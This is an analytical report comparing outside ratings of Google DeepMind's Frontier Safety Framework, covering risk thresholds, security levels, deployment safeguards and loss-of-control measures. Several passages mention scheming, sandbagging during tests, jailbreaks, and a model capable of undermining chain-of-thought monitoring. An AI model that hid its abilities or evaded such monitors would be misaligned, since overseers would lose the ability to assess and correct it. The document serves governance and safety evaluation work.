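The Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions are much more alike. FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two under current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Military use had been a governance indicator in December 2024 but was missing from both 2025 editions. These additions cannot explain much of Google DeepMind's decline. Its current harms score was 2.10, so it could have fallen by at most 0.10 without dropping below a C, which would have lowered the overall score by less than 0.02.

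The change of panel could have mattered more. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. Between the last two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, and one was half a grade point stricter than the person they replaced, that alone would lower a company's score by 0.07, which is how much Google DeepMind lost. But a reviewer who was stricter with every company would have lowered the other leaders' scores equally, and Anthropic lost only 0.01 and OpenAI 0.03. The panel change could still explain the result if the new reviewers were harder on Google DeepMind in particular.

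The number of companies matters less because reviewers grade against absolute standards, so adding Mistral in 2026 should not have affected Google DeepMind's score. Ranking third of nine sounds a little better than ranking third of eight, but the same three companies have led every edition.

The products that reviewers assess also change between editions. They assessed Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both 2025 editions, so a change in the risk assessment grade can reflect how Google tested or documented one model. The Summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, four months before Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

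### Confidential grades and unverified evidence

FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only averages and unattributed quotations. This may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it hides how much they disagree. An average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. FLI required at least three grades per domain in Winter 2025 but mentions no minimum in its description of the Summer 2026 method.

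Readers can occasionally tell from the published scores that reviewers disagreed. Google DeepMind's D- for existential safety in Summer 2025 was an average of 0.77. Given the other companies' scores in that domain, either three or all six reviewers must have graded it. In both cases, an average of 0.77 requires at least one F and at least one D or better, so the reviewers disagreed about whether Google DeepMind had failed. Since FLI no longer publishes domain scores, readers can't make the same check for Summer 2026.

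A more serious limit, which FLI acknowledges, is that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about good ones. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting model weights from theft, so FLI has no indicator for that spending. Google's framework recommends security levels for its most capable models, and a reviewer can give Google DeepMind credit for them without knowing whether the company meets them.

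## AI Lab Watch and university comparisons

In July 2025, AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind second of seven companies with 21%, behind Anthropic (27%) and ahead of OpenAI (17%) and Meta (5%). SaferAI and FLI both ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind that month. University researchers have also compared the companies, though mostly on openness or on promises that predate the safety frameworks. Google came third of sixteen in one of these studies and fifth of thirteen in another.

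### How AI Lab Watch reached 21%

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the site, worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as unfunded and unaffiliated. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The scores therefore show how the companies looked in mid-2025, when Google was still using version 2.0 of its framework.

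Stein-Perlman lists actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and collects public information on whether they take them. He groups the actions into seven categories and weights each one by its current importance for safety and by how much his criteria can show about it. None of the categories is specifically about the published framework, so a company's score depends mainly on what it does.

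These were the marks on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 44% | 32% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 68% | 37% | 28% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
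| Sharing risk information | 8% | 13% | 35% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | | **21%** | **27%** | **17%** | **5%** |

("Scheming" means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures in order to gain power.)

Google DeepMind's total is the sum of its marks multiplied by their weights:

(29 × 0.27) + (8 × 0.21) + (56 × 0.14) + (4 × 0.12) + (5 × 0.12) + (13 × 0.08) + (26 × 0.06) = 21.03

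Risk assessment and safety research supply 15.7 of those 21 points, although they carry only 41% of the weight. Safety research contributed the most to Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI, adding 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for planning and 1.3 for scheming. OpenAI made up 1.5 points on sharing risk information and 0.8 on risk assessment. Risk assessment also accounts for about 4 of the 6.4 points by which Anthropic leads Google DeepMind. Different weights would change these gaps.

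Companies earn marks for research by working on extreme risks, publishing the results so that competitors can use them, and giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models. Google DeepMind's large output of safety research helps explain its 56% in this category, though the company received no credit for that research in SaferAI's 2025 ratings.

The 5% for security was low, but it was the highest mark in the category. Stein-Perlman asks whether companies are preparing to protect their models and code from top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, and to have that protection ready by the time AI greatly speeds up research. This is SL5 on RAND's scale, one level above the strongest protection that Google's framework recommends for any capability. No company was close to it, so the low mark reflects the demanding standard more than any weakness particular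 to Google.

Google DeepMind's 4% for misuse prevention is harder to excuse. This category measures whether a company is preparing to stop catastrophic misuse by customers who reach its models through an API (the connection that lets outside software use a model). Anthropic also scored poorly, at 12%, but that was three times Google DeepMind's score. Google DeepMind trailed by more on sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, where Anthropic and OpenAI both scored more than 30%. That fits the complaints about Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

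A company that matched the best mark in all seven AI Lab Watch categories would have scored only about 29%. The comparable figure for SaferAI's ratings was 54%, but it combines the best marks criterion by criterion, which produces a higher figure than combining whole categories. Anthropic was within two points of the AI Lab Watch figure, so it had few better practices to copy from the rest of the industry. Google DeepMind could have gained about eight points by copying its competitors.

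Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI seems to have narrowed before the site stopped being updated. In Stein-Perlman's last version, Google DeepMind's research mark appears to have fallen from 56% to 52%, while OpenAI's mark for misuse prevention rose from 5% to 9%. If the weights and the marks for planning and information sharing stayed the same, the lead fell from 3.6 points to about 2.1.

Differences of that size are too small to rely on. Stein-Perlman calls the marks and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses his written comments more than his numbers. When he announced the rebuilt scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader called it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman responded to doubts about the numbers by saying that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better substitute.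 The order of the top three is probably more meaningful than the percentages, and the gap between those three and the other companies is more meaningful still.

### Stein-Perlman's written criticism

Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind second on his scorecard but was harsh about its framework. His first reaction to version 1.0, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, was that it might not deserve to be classed with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it contained no commitments. It also said little about how test results would change the company's safety practices, and the deployment safeguards it mentioned were vague and dealt only with misuse. He hoped that Google had rushed the document out before the Seoul summit and would soon follow it with something stronger, but version 2.0 came almost nine months later.

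*DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), published on 18 May, the day after the framework, used Google's testing schedule as one of its main examples. Google planned to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It also planned to set its warning signs early enough that a model could not go from "no warning" to a critical capability level (CCL) between tests. This reasoning is sound if the tests happen on time. But Google described the schedule as an "aim", so it could miss a round without breaking any promise, and the framework did not cover testing a model after release.

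Parts of this criticism are out of date. Google has since added measures against deceptive models, and reaching a CCL now triggers a safety case. But in December 2025, SaferAI still marked version 3.0 down for soft wording. A researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, has since reviewed version 3.1.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman turned from companies' policies to the dangerous-capability tests they run under them. He announced a second website, AISafetyClaims.org, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. The site examined the tests that companies had published, and he knew of almost nobody else doing that work. It was meant to check whether the evidence in a company's report supports the company's conclusion, and it gives no overall ranking. He tentatively planned to extend it to safeguards and safety cases.

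In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic reported test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. This was especially true for biological and cyber threats, where the models often scored well. Without an explanation, outsiders couldn't tell what score a company would have considered dangerous.

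He also argued that the companies underestimated their models because they failed to draw out their full capabilities, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge by how much. Both problems matter for Google's framework, which relies on early warning tests to show when a model is approaching a CCL. If the tests underestimate the model, or if nobody has decided what result counts as a warning, the safeguards may never be applied, however well the policy describes them, and none of the framework ratings would reflect this.

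Stein-Perlman was unsure how much improving the tests would help. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that he didn't expect their results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions, and he called the safety frameworks "quite weak or at least vague".

Soon afterwards, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Such a model could substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. A company that says this can no longer argue that its model is harmless, so it has to block dangerous answers and stop extremists from stealing the model's weights. The companies said they blocked dangerous answers with classifiers (programs that screen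 the model's outputs). Google DeepMind's case for safety had therefore come to depend on misuse prevention and security, the two categories in which AI Lab Watch gave it its lowest marks. The security category requires much more than keeping out extremists, so the 4% for misuse prevention is more worrying than the security score.

### Promises to the White House

Google did better in a study of whether companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden administration. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. Google was among the first seven to sign, in July 2023.

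The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitments cover red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report vulnerabilities, watermarking, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI for major social problems. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

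Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%. OpenAI satisfied 25, Anthropic 24, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The average was 53%. Each indicator was worth 3.3 points, and the scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, so the order of the top four could easily have been different.

Most of what Google missed can be inferred. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two with documented red-teaming for every risk area in the commitment. Those two indicators would have brought Google level with OpenAI. No company satisfied a third indicator, on helping citizens understand AI.

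Google also seems to have earned only one of the three points for protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies got none, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, which leaves one point each for Google and Amazon. (The results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody got full marks.) Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to keep security details private, so a company that missed a point may still have had the protection.

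Google and Inflection were the only companies to receive credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Google received it for including its teams' assessments in its pre-launch process.

A score of 77% is far above anything Google has received from SaferAI or AI Lab Watch, mainly because the test is easier. Many of the commitments are vague, and the researchers gave credit for the minimum that could reasonably count as keeping them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company could also get a point for doing something it would have done anyway.

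The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, when Google had only version 1.0 of its framework and had not yet released Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose launch critics said broke these same commitments. The study supports the view that Google had a reasonable record on its 2023 commitments by then, though its disclosures were weak on model security. It doesn't show whether that record has held up since.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

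*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of Stanford's annual index of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point per indicator. Of the indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and labour used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and the effects of that use.

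Google scored 41 for Gemini 2.5 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), almost exactly the average. It came behind IBM (95), two smaller companies that sell to businesses, and Anthropic (46), but ahead of OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI got none of the four points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford HAI's summary of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, also pointed to Google's long delay in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5.

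Google's score fell six points from 2024, less than Meta's 29 or OpenAI's 14. These drops don't cleanly measure growing secrecy, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

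Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Google was one of seven companies that wrote their own. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents. All thirteen could then respond to their initial scores, and this raised the scores by almost ten points on average. Anthropic beat Google by five points without writing its own report, which makes its lead a little more impressive.

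Only about a dozen of the 100 indicators overlap with a safety framework. One gives a point for disclosing risk thresholds, and others cover outside testing, protection against theft and oversight before release. Each counts as much as disclosing how much water the company used to train the model. A company also gets a point for releasing the weights openly, which Google's framework aims to prevent when a model is dangerous enough. IBM's 95 therefore doesn't mean that IBM manages severe risks better than Google or Anthropic. In the White House study, IBM got no credit for protecting model weights.

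The two academic studies are closely related. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the first edition of the index. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they had already finalised every score, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Google's middling result does not suggest favouritism.

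### Comparisons that give Google no grade

The most recent university assessment is the least informative about Google. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found "varying levels of alignment" and called for better documentation and controls, particularly in risk assessment and in what companies do after release. eWeek reports no score or ranking for any of the four.

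The practices probably come from Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025), a guide for developers of general-purpose AI. The same Berkeley team argued in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that governments should make such standards mandatory, so it has a policy position of its own, as FLI does. The groups also overlap, since Jessica Newman, who co-wrote the guide, sat on FLI's panel until the Winter 2025 edition. If Berkeley publishes separate results for Google, they will be useful mainly because the assessment is recent enough to cover 2026 policies, though perhaps not version 3.1, which appeared in the same month.

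METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives no scores either. METR began with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and identified their shared components, which include capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. In the March 2025 edition, METR (2025) checked whether nine newer policies had the same components. The December 2025 edition covers twelve policies, including version 3.0 of Google's.

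This is a good way to find out what a policy contains, but it shows little about how firm or demanding the policy is. Two companies can both have conditions for halting deployment even if one has promised to stop and the other has said only that it might. Google DeepMind was also one of the three companies whose policies were used to make the original list of components, so it would be surprising if its framework lacked many of them. METR has a stake in these policies because it introduced the concept in 2023.

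MIRI is a research institute that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines five companies' frameworks, including version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's, and concludes that none of the companies has an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk. The paper compares the companies with mature safety fields, where engineers plan for accidents far smaller than human extinction and inspect systems that can't try to deceive them. MIRI argues that AI companies face higher stakes and systems that might deceive them, yet still fall short of what those fields expect.

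SaferAI uses a similar comparison and also finds that every company falls short, but it then measures which comes closest. If MIRI is right, Google DeepMind's place in a ranking matters very little, because even the best framework would be inadequate. SaferAI is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether Google could do better by adopting something a competitor already does.

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more thorough test in 2024. Their rubric grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders choose a grade. Two criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it would keep working as conditions change. Three cover whether the company can and will follow it, including whether the responsible staff have enough power and resources. The last two cover transparency and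 outside scrutiny.

The first pair assesses whether a process is any good, which SaferAI's checklist mostly does not, but it is also much harder to grade. Two experts can agree that Google's framework includes a safety case and still disagree about whether Google would reject a weak one. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric: a survey of experts, a Delphi study (in which experts grade separately, read each other's reasoning and then revise), or an audit. FLI's panel already works much like the survey. Only an audit would let the graders see internal evidence, and Google would have to agree to it.

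## What raters say about thresholds and safeguards

According to SaferAI's marks for version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind names the main risks and sets security goals to match them, but doesn't state how much harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues publish the marks for each criterion in a table that runs from identifying risks, through risk tolerance and thresholds, to safeguards.

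| What SaferAI marked | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Top mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 75% |
| Justifying exclusions | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10% | OpenAI, 50% |
| Risk modelling | 13% | 29% | 18% | 41% | Meta, 41% |
| Describing the risk tolerance | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | Meta, 75% |
| Thresholds in words | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, 50% |
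| Thresholds in numbers | 10% | 25% | 25% | 0% | Four companies, 25% |
| Security goals in words | 75% | 50% | 10% | 75% | G42, 90% |
| Security goals in numbers | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Linking thresholds to safeguards | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Security measures | 25% | 40% | 40% | 10% | Amazon, 74% |
| Deployment safeguards | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25% | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, 40% |
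| Measures against loss of control | 22% | 14% | 30% | 8% | OpenAI, 30% |

(Anthropic's marks are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.)

### Identifying risks

For classifying known risks, Google DeepMind scored 43%, second only to OpenAI's 63%. This score averages the first two rows of the table. The two companies tie on coverage, so OpenAI's whole lead comes from explaining what it leaves out. Google was the only one of the twelve to cover all four areas that SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and machine learning R&D. OpenAI divides the risk of AI systems acting on their own into more parts, including self-replication and sandbagging (hiding abilities during tests).

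Google's 10% for justifying exclusions looks too low. Under SaferAI's checklist, a company can do well either by justifying each omission or by covering every listed risk and breaking loss of control down further. Stelling and colleagues themselves report that Google did the second. SaferAI's notes on coverage begin by listing harmful manipulation among the risks Google covers but end with the statement that "persuasion is excluded". The remark is probably left over from SaferAI's assessment of version 2.0, which had no manipulation threshold.

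SaferAI has grounds for withholding full marks. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind left misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) off its formal list of risk domains. Google explained only in a footnote that this work was exploratory, and it gave no reason for omitting risks such as self-replication. But the criterion carries 5% of the total score, and raising Google's mark on it to OpenAI's 50% would lift Google's risk identification score from 22% to 30% and its overall score by two points, enough to pass Meta.

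Google scored zero on searching for risks that nobody has identified yet, as did eight other companies. The remaining three scored 10% or less. NVIDIA got its credit for writing that it may test for "emerging risks", while Google got none for a similar statement, that it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other areas. SaferAI wants companies to run a dedicated search before each release and to report the searchers' expertise, time and access to the model.

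For risk modelling, Google scored 13%, against 41% for Meta and 31% for xAI. Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each of its four risk areas, but its framework doesn't include them. Since Google derives its CCLs from those scenarios, outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level. Meta publishes scenarios, including one in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and carries out an entire ransom or theft operation by itself. xAI sets out five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Google also scored 0% for having outsiders check its risk models, while Anthropic, G42 and xAI each scored 50%.

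### Risk tolerance

SaferAI gave Google 10% for describing its risk tolerance, the lowest mark, along with NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere. SaferAI accepts a description in words for this criterion, so Google did not lose marks for lacking numbers. Meta scored 75% because it lists outcomes that it says it must strive to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google promises to reduce the risk of "severe harm" to an "acceptable" or "appropriate" level, but defines none of these terms.

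SaferAI's notes call this language "vague and discretionary", and the text of version 3.0 supports that description. Google DeepMind lists factors it could weigh, including how widely it will release a model and how well other companies protect theirs. None of these factors sets a limit, so a reader couldn't use the list to predict whether the company would release a particular model.

The comparison with Meta is slightly unfair to Google. SaferAI also criticised Google for setting no acceptance criteria for misalignment, whereas Meta's framework doesn't mention loss of control, so Meta had one fewer hard case to describe. xAI scored 50% without setting a tolerance for loss of control. But Meta and xAI both describe a limit for misuse, and Google doesn't.

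SaferAI was more lenient about how Google sets its risk tolerance. It gave Google 10% for consulting the public or regulators, and gave every other company 0%. But in the passage SaferAI cites, Google says only that its yearly review draws on research and information from industry forums, neither of which is a consultation about how much risk people would accept.

### Thresholds

Google scored 25% for defining its thresholds in words, half what Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored. SaferAI found the definitions vague. Stelling and colleagues also object that Google has only one level for each risk, except for instrumental reasoning, the ability that might let a model get around human oversight. The three higher-scoring companies use tiers, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", with a different response at each, so they have to plan for greater dangers before their models pose them.

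SaferAI's objection about levels is only partly right. It holds for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, which each had a single threshold. But version 3.0 has separate ML R&D thresholds for acceleration and automation, and Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for automation. That works as a graded response, even though Google labels both thresholds "level 1". The error makes little difference to the ranking, because even a mark of 50% on this criterion would add only about half a point to Google's overall score.

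Google's vague wording is a bigger problem. SaferAI picks out phrases that Google could turn into numbers, including "sufficient uplift", "severe scale" and "historical rates". The last comes from the acceleration threshold, which a model reaches when its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than before. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is much more specific: a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. People with the same data could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but this leaves far less room for disagreement than Google's wording. Even so, OpenAI got only 25% for numerical thresholds.

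A threshold also depends on testing often enough to notice that a model has reached it. Google got 10% for how often it tests, because version 3.0 has no fixed schedule. Anthropic got 100% for specifying both time intervals and increases in computing power. Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. Google aimed for a similar schedule in version 1.0 but later dropped it. Google did better on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, with 50%, though OpenAI got 90% for describing several ways to do it.

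Google's highest mark on thresholds was 50% for monitoring changes in risk outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Meta came next with 25%. Part of SaferAI's evidence is that Google tracks how much AI has sped up its own research, which is useful but reveals little about attackers. Google also promises to review "model independent information" without explaining what that includes. The mark therefore seems high, although the criterion counts for only about half a percent of the total.

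The Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint in its Summer 2026 index, published after version 3.1 of Google's framework, and advised Google to make its thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered". It gave Meta the same advice, told OpenAI to make its thresholds externally enforceable as well, and told Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Because the complaint applies to all four leading companies, it can't by itself explain why Google's framework got a lower grade than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

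The TCLs in version 3.1 partly meet the request for tiers, although cyber and manipulation still have only one level each. The new tiers are also not measurable, because the glossary Google DeepMind added in that version does not define "severe" or "significant" harm.

### Applying the CBRN threshold

The CBRN threshold set by Google DeepMind shows what this vagueness means in practice. A model reaches it when its help to people with low to medium resources would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Two other companies put numbers on the kind of harm they have in mind:

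- **OpenAI** defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **xAI** refers to more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

Suppose testers conclude that a new model would help a small, poorly funded group carry out a chemical attack that kills about 300 people. That death toll is above xAI's threshold and below OpenAI's. Under Google's framework, the model's classification depends on whether 300 deaths count as "severe". If they do, the model has reached the CCL, so Google must write a safety case and recommends SL2+ security. If they are only "significant", the model has reached the TCL, so Google must assess the remaining risk, but it needs no safety case and recommends no particular security level. Reviewers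 could reach either conclusion without contradicting the framework.

The word "expected" creates a second ambiguity. Suppose instead that the attack would kill 5,000 people, and that the model raises the chance of it each year by one in a thousand. The additional expected harm is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 deaths a year. Five deaths would probably not count as severe if Google means the expected harm, but 5,000 almost certainly would if it means the harm from the attack itself.

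OpenAI's definition specifies how bad the attack is but not how likely it has to be, so SaferAI gave OpenAI only 10% for combining harms with probabilities. A complete risk tolerance would include both, as in SaferAI's example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

OpenAI's figure for economic damage is at least a hundred times xAI's, yet SaferAI gave both companies 50% for describing their risk tolerance. SaferAI gives credit for stating a limit, whether or not it is strict. Google could therefore improve its score by choosing a very high number, which would make its decisions easier to check but not necessarily safer.

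### Whether precise numbers are premature

In both versions, Google DeepMind explains that it avoids firm limits because "the science of AI risk assessment is still developing", so its assessments will often involve subjective judgment. It aims for safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". An exact threshold might give a false impression of accuracy if nobody can reliably measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the related argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk.

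In its notes on risk tolerance, SaferAI accepts that the science is immature, but replies that Google will "nonetheless" operate with some tolerance and so could state the one it currently uses. This is a good reply, because Google implicitly decides that the remaining risk is acceptable whenever it releases a model, however uncertain the science is.

Other companies' frameworks are further evidence that Google could do more. Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent without precise numbers, while OpenAI and xAI give figures for severity. None of them had to wait for better ways to measure risk. To define "severe", Google mainly has to decide what it means by the word. Google has also used a number before. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 dropped it.

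Google's argument is stronger for probabilities. No company scored above 10% for including probabilities in its risk tolerance, and all twelve scored zero for quantifying both severity and probability. SaferAI can't point to another company that has solved this problem. A company could still publish a rough estimate with a wide margin of error, but nobody has shown that such an estimate would improve its decisions.

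xAI's experience suggests another reason why companies avoid numbers. The draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The thresholds evidently did not bind xAI. But they did allow outsiders to notice what had happened, which would have been much harder with a threshold like Google's.

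### Security levels

Google did best on security goals. SaferAI gave it 63% for stating how well it should protect a model at each capability threshold, ahead of G42 (45%), Meta (38%), Anthropic (30%) and OpenAI (5%). OpenAI did badly because it didn't state what level of protection would be enough.

Google leads because of the RAND scale, which describes each class of attacker in some detail. One tier covers operations up to roughly what one person with broad security skills could do in several weeks with $10,000. SaferAI treats such details as partly quantitative, so it gave Google 50% for numerical goals. Anthropic was the only other company to score above zero. SaferAI withheld the other half of Google's score mainly because RAND says that a system should "likely" stop these attacks, without giving a probability.

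SaferAI also credits Google for giving reasons. For cyber capabilities, for instance, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal the model, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation make the cost of higher security unjustified. Readers can see the trade-off Google is making, even if they disagree with it.

The reasoning for CBRN is less convincing. Google argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help have limited resources and are therefore unlikely to be capable of stealing its weights. But a different, more capable group could steal the weights and leak them, and Google warns in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging. Version 3.1 raises the recommendation from SL2 to SL2+ but keeps the argument about limited resources.

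SaferAI's 75% score for security goals stated in words may be too generous. In its notes, SaferAI criticises Google for promising only a level "generally aligned" with RAND's, but doesn't address Google's freedom to depart from its own recommended levels, for example if Google decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. SaferAI normally gives less credit for promises that leave this much discretion.

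Google scored much lower, at 25%, on the measures it would use to reach these goals. Its framework lists the kinds of protection that each level "may include", such as access management and physical security. Amazon scored 74%, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Amazon also uses formal methods, mathematical checks that critical parts of a system behave as intended. Google cites penetration testing (having people try to break in) as evidence that its security works, but it does not commit to having outsiders verify the results.

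OpenAI's security section describes the measures for "High" capability models in detail but doesn't state the goal those measures have to meet, while Google's states the goal with less detail on measures. Google's approach is better for judging whether its ambitions are adequate, since goals stay current longer than measures, but OpenAI's gives outsiders more to check. A framework with both goals and detailed measures would score well above either company's.

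### Deployment safeguards

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share the top mark for deployment safeguards, which is only 40%. Google DeepMind says its safeguards for models that reach a misuse CCL "may include" measures such as account moderation, jailbreak detection and bug bounties. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.) SaferAI gave this list 50% for precision. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have similar lists but got 25%, because they don't specify which measures apply at which capability level. Google offers the same list for all three misuse risks, so it doesn't really specify this either, but it does make clear that reaching a CCL triggers the process.

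Google lacks a standard for deciding when these safeguards are good enough. OpenAI leads on this criterion with 75% because it sets three targets for misuse safeguards: resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring that detects harmful use, and limits on who gets access. Google got 50% for naming factors to consider, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it resists jailbreaks. No company commits to a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Companies would have to choose a number here too, but they already run the tests that would produce the data.

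Google's safety cases are meant to connect the safeguards to the risk. SaferAI gave Google 50% for this link, twice the next-highest score, because Google describes in more detail than anyone else what a safety case could consider. It can cover how likely people are to misuse the model, what would happen if they got past the safeguards, and how often similar incidents have occurred.

SaferAI's own criterion is considerably stricter. It requires a company to show in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk below its tolerance, and to state how confident it is. Google writes the safety case only after a model has reached the threshold, and it gives no confidence level or safety margin. Google also explicitly allows safeguards to be judged against other companies' standards, which the criterion rules out. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker protection,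 Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. That may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

More basically, Google has no clear risk tolerance for the safety case to meet. An engineer can't show that a bridge is strong enough without knowing what load it has to carry. Google's top mark for linking thresholds to safeguards therefore depends more on its risk tolerance, which scored 10%, than SaferAI's separate scores show. Defining "severe" and "acceptable" would make the safety cases more useful even if Google changed nothing else about them.

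### Loss of control

Google scored only 22% for measures against loss of control, but the median was 6% and only OpenAI scored higher, with 30%. Google was the only company to set tiered capability thresholds for misalignment. It got the highest mark, 50%, for recognising that its safeguards rest on assumptions, for example about how inclined a model is to misbehave. SaferAI wanted Google to spell out these assumptions and test them.

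Version 3.0 has two levels for this risk. The first has almost the same definition as the later stealth and situational awareness TCL, and Google DeepMind suggests handling it with an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. At the second level, the model could undermine control even with such monitoring. Google DeepMind proposes no safeguard for that level and says only that it is "actively researching approaches". It calls the whole section illustrative.

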